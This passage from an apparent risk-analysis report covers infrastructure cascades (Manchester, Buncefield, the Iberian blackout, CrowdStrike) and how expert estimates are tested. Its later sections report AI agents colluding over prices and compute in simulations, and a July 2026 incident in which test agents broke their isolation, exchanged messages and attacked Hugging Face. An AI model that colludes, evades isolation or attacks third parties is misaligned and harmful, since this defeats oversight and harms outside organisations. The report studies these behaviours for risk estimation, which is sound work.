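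Van Eeten and colleagues found no sign of a wide array of unknown dependencies, yet many of the utility companies and operators who spoke to Bloomfield, Chozos and Nobles had been surprised by a dependency, although they knew the subject well. Both findings can be true, because people can know that one sector depends on another without knowing the details. When a fire in tunnels under Manchester damaged cables that served the ambulance service, several banks and about 130,000 homes and businesses, the dependence of health services on telecoms was already familiar, but the number of services that relied on the same tunnels was a surprise.

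The effect of the December 2005 Buncefield explosion on hospitals was harder to foresee. The explosion, at an oil depot in southern England, badly damaged the nearby premises of an IT company whose servers held patient records and admission systems for several hospitals. A reasonable map of sectors would not link oil storage to hospital admissions, so a panel could have found the link only by asking what stood next to the depot.

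For planning, this suggests that analysts should start with energy and telecoms and spend most of the experts' time on particular sites. Experts can still add rarer links, but they should say how long a failure would have to last before each link mattered.

Van Eeten and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that their findings weaken the case for more intrusive government oversight of infrastructure. The evidence that most cascades stop quickly supports this only if the others do little damage. In the branching model with R at 0.9, about one in 60 cascades accounted for a third of all failures, and a regulator concerned with those rare cascades would learn little from typical ones.

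### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Researchers can also test expert judgements by comparing recent disasters with maps and warnings written beforehand. The consequences of a blackout were well known before Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025. More than ten years earlier, Ouyang had listed the failure of traffic signals, water pumps, cash machines, mobile networks and petrol pumps. A planner could have used that list alone to map most of the ways other systems depend on the power grid.

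The cause of the Spanish grid failure is a harder test of the expert judgements. According to ITPro's *Why cyber attacks on critical national infrastructure are such a huge threat*, it was a voltage surge that the grid could not handle, although early reports suggested a cyberattack and the Spanish authorities investigated that possibility. Bell and colleagues' event tree for grid collapse starts with low frequency, low voltage, overloads or oscillations, but not high voltage.

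Their panel was judging a different grid. A surge could also still enter the tree at a later point, for example if it disconnected power stations and the frequency then fell. The experts' estimates for the steps after that might be sound, but the total would leave out any starting condition missing from the list. A panel can prevent this by asking at the start what else could trigger a collapse, and by adding a branch for causes nobody has named.

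The early reports also show how databases built from the news can mislead. Anyone who recorded the cause in the first few days might have entered a cyberattack, which would have seemed to confirm an arrow from computer security to power. Analysts should list the cause as undetermined until investigators have reported.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers in many sectors at once. This was mainly a common-cause failure, because the affected computers all ran the same software.

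Experts had described this kind of failure years earlier. A 2017 guide for governments from the GFCE, an international forum on cybersecurity, warned that a weakness in one leading manufacturer's products could affect critical systems widely, and it mentioned malfunctioning updates. *Analyzing the Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructures*, a chapter by Klaver and Luiijf written before the outage, named shared software as a possible cause of simultaneous failures and gave the example of a vulnerability in Citrix products.

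These warnings were correct but general. A hospital could learn from them that it might share a weakness with thousands of other organisations, but not which of its many software suppliers to worry about. The definition of common-cause failure that Klaver and Luiijf quote also requires the affected infrastructures to be in the same location or area. It fits damage from a hurricane, but not a software failure that occurs on every continent on the same day.

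Some mapping methods would have been more likely than others to reveal the shared security software behind the outage. Experts who scored how strongly airports affect hospitals would have had no reason to mention it. Preliminary Interdependency Analysis does better because analysts check in its fourth stage whether services run the same software. But an analyst who examined only one region or sector could still have missed how many other regions or sectors used it.

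Databases of cascades can misclassify failures that have a shared cause. A coder who reads that a computer failure has grounded flights may record a cascade from telecoms and computing to transport. If there are many such entries, one-way paths out of telecoms will look more common than they are, and an expert who correctly blames a shared cause will seem wrong.

Some links become visible only after a failure has started. The GFCE guide describes an outage in New Zealand in which customers' phones lost one radio network, all tried to reconnect, and overloaded the equipment of another. Once someone has recorded an incident like this, other panels can ask whether the same thing could happen in their own systems.

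### Experiments with groups of AI agents

For AI agents, controlled experiments can partly replace the missing incident records. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (March 2026), Huang, Jiang and colleagues simulated 15 ways in which a group of agents can go wrong. They repeated each simulation several times, keeping the agents' roles, instructions and goals the same and changing only the conditions of interaction, such as who could message whom. They defined failure in advance and measured it from outside the group.

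In one simulation, several agents competed for a limited supply of cheap computing time and could pay a fee to guarantee their place in the queue. Some pairs of agents gave each other priority and delayed the rest. In another simulation, agents acting as sellers kept prices high without any explicit agreement. Warnings against collusion or unfairness often did not stop such behaviour when it benefited the agents and nothing in the environment enforced the rules.

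Other simulations tested group decisions. A majority of agents could sway the outcome even when the moderator's opening instructions favoured the opposite view. When one agent appeared to have authority, later agents repeatedly abandoned plans that met the required standards and adopted its position. An organisation that adds a reviewing agent therefore can't assume that the reviewer will remain independent after reading the other agents' positions.

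Agents with fixed roles did worst when their instructions were moderately ambiguous, a result that experts would find difficult to predict. The agents followed clear instructions and worked out their own arrangement when instructions were very vague, but with partial instructions their attempts to adapt clashed with their assigned roles. An expert who expected success rates of 90% with clear instructions and 80% with vague ones would probably guess about 85% for moderately ambiguous ones, which would be too optimistic.

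Huang and colleagues describe these group failures as frequent and conclude that existing safeguards on individual agents are not enough to prevent them. This is evidence against the view of the panellist in the 272-expert study who thought controls on single systems would deal with most of the problem. It is weaker evidence about how much damage such failures would do, because the simulations measured whether a failure occurred in an artificial task.

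The word "frequent" also covers a wide range of rates. A risk model needs the rate for a particular type of agent, task and arrangement, and changing any of these can change the rate considerably. In the competition for computing time, for example, the experimenters varied the fee to see how it affected the agents' behaviour. An analyst who borrows a rate from that simulation should record the fee with it.

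### Testing whether models make the same mistakes

Agents can also fail together without contact, because different language models may make the same mistakes. An organisation can measure this with the same kind of test as for the three invoice agents, but it should also count how often the models give the same wrong answer.

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions with four options, and each gets 200 wrong. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 40 questions. If the three wrong options were also equally likely to be chosen, the models would give the same wrong answer on about 13. Suppose instead that the test shows both models wrong on 120 questions, with the same wrong answer on 90. The second model is then wrong on 60% of the questions the first gets wrong, three times its overall error rate.

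Wrong answers are more dangerous when both models give the same one. A company that compares the two models' answers would notice a disagreement on 30 of the 120 questions, but on the other 90 the answers would match and so seem correct.

Models may share many errors because they learned the same falsehoods, or because some questions are hard or badly worded, like the ransom question that misled both models in Lorenz and Fritz's study. The risk is the same whatever the cause, but replacing one of the models won't help if the question is the problem.

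Any measured rate applies only to the questions in the test. Two models may share few errors on arithmetic but many on forged invoices. A test used for a cascade model should therefore use the kind of inputs the agents will handle at work.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An investigation published in August by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

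The exchange matters as much for risk analysis as the number of attackers. A map based on the test's design would have shown 1,200 unconnected agents. An expert who relied on it might have treated the agents as independent and expected that one agent's misbehaviour would not spread to others. One panellist in the 272-expert study had worried most about agents that coordinate and exploit weaknesses faster than people can intervene, and the incident shows that coordination was a realistic concern.

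About 58% of the agents took part, but this is not the probability that an agent will join an attack. If the 1,200 agents had acted independently, the figure would estimate that probability to within about three percentage points. Because they were in contact, one agent's decision could affect many others, and in another run almost all of them might join, or none. If their decisions had a correlation of 0.5, the 1,200 agents would provide only as much information as two independent ones, according to the formula for experts with shared errors.

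An analyst also can't tell from the incident how often such attacks happen without knowing how many similar tests ended without one. One attack in ten such tests would be far more worrying than one in ten thousand. Developers have these counts, and publishing them would help others estimate the risk even if the details of each test stayed confidential.

### Using records to test and correct experts

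Recorded failures can supply seed questions for testing experts. An analyst might ask what share of infrastructure incidents reported in the British press spread to another infrastructure. The question has to mention the press, because an expert thinking of all failures could give a much lower figure and still be right.

The definition of the event matters as much as its source. Bell and colleagues call major blackouts very rare, while Ouyang cites a finding that major blackouts in the United States happen about every four months on average. The American figure covers blackouts that affect at least a million people, whereas Bell and colleagues were concerned with the collapse of a whole grid. Experts asked only about a "major blackout" could be marked wrong because they assumed a different definition from the one used to score their answers.

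Seed questions about dependence can come from studies that begin with a known failure. *Empirical Framework for Characterizing Infrastructure Failure Interdependencies* uses media reports and official sources to examine which other systems failed after large power cuts during the 2003 North American blackout, the 1998 Quebec ice storm and three 2004 Florida hurricanes. A question such as "When the power failed, how many of these water systems also failed?" directly tests an expert's estimate of a conditional probability.

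Records can also provide a starting rate, which an expert panel then adjusts. Suppose a panel puts the chance that a certain type of failure will spread at 30%, and the analyst gives that judgement as much weight as 20 recorded incidents. Combining it with the British record of 19 cascades in 125 incidents gives

(0.30 × 20 + 19) / (20 + 125) = 17%

The press record is biased, so the analyst may give it only as much weight as 25 unbiased incidents, which raises the estimate to 22%. No formula can determine the size of this discount, but writing it down lets other people see how much of the estimate comes from the record and how much from the panel.

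With AI agents, analysts can create new seed questions whenever they need them. Before an experiment like the one on computing time, they could ask experts in what share of runs a few agents will monopolise the cheap supply, then run the experiment and score the answers within days. Experts could not have read the results beforehand. Analysts would do best to use several models and tasks, because unexpected behaviour in a single model could make every expert look badly calibrated.

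### Why laboratory rates may not hold in real use

Experimenters choose situations in which a failure is possible, and these may be uncommon in real use. If agents collude in 20% of runs when supplies are scarce and they can see one another's prices, but only one real transaction in 500 meets those conditions, the rate in real use would be 0.04%. A system that handles a million transactions a year would still have 400 cases.

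Real conditions can also be worse than the experiment. A simulation may last an hour, while deployed agents have months to find a profitable strategy. They may deal with agents the experimenters never included, and the Hugging Face incident shows they may find ways to communicate that nobody planned. But a company can add spending limits and human checks that the simulation lacked.

Experts can estimate these differences separately instead of guessing one overall correction. A purchasing manager may know how often supplies run short, and an auditor may know how many suspicious prices staff would notice. If staff would catch half of the 400 cases, about 200 would remain. The company could then check this figure against a random sample of real transactions. If the sample suggests far more cases, the analyst should first check whether shortages are more common than the manager thought, because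 shortages can be counted without knowing anything about the agents.
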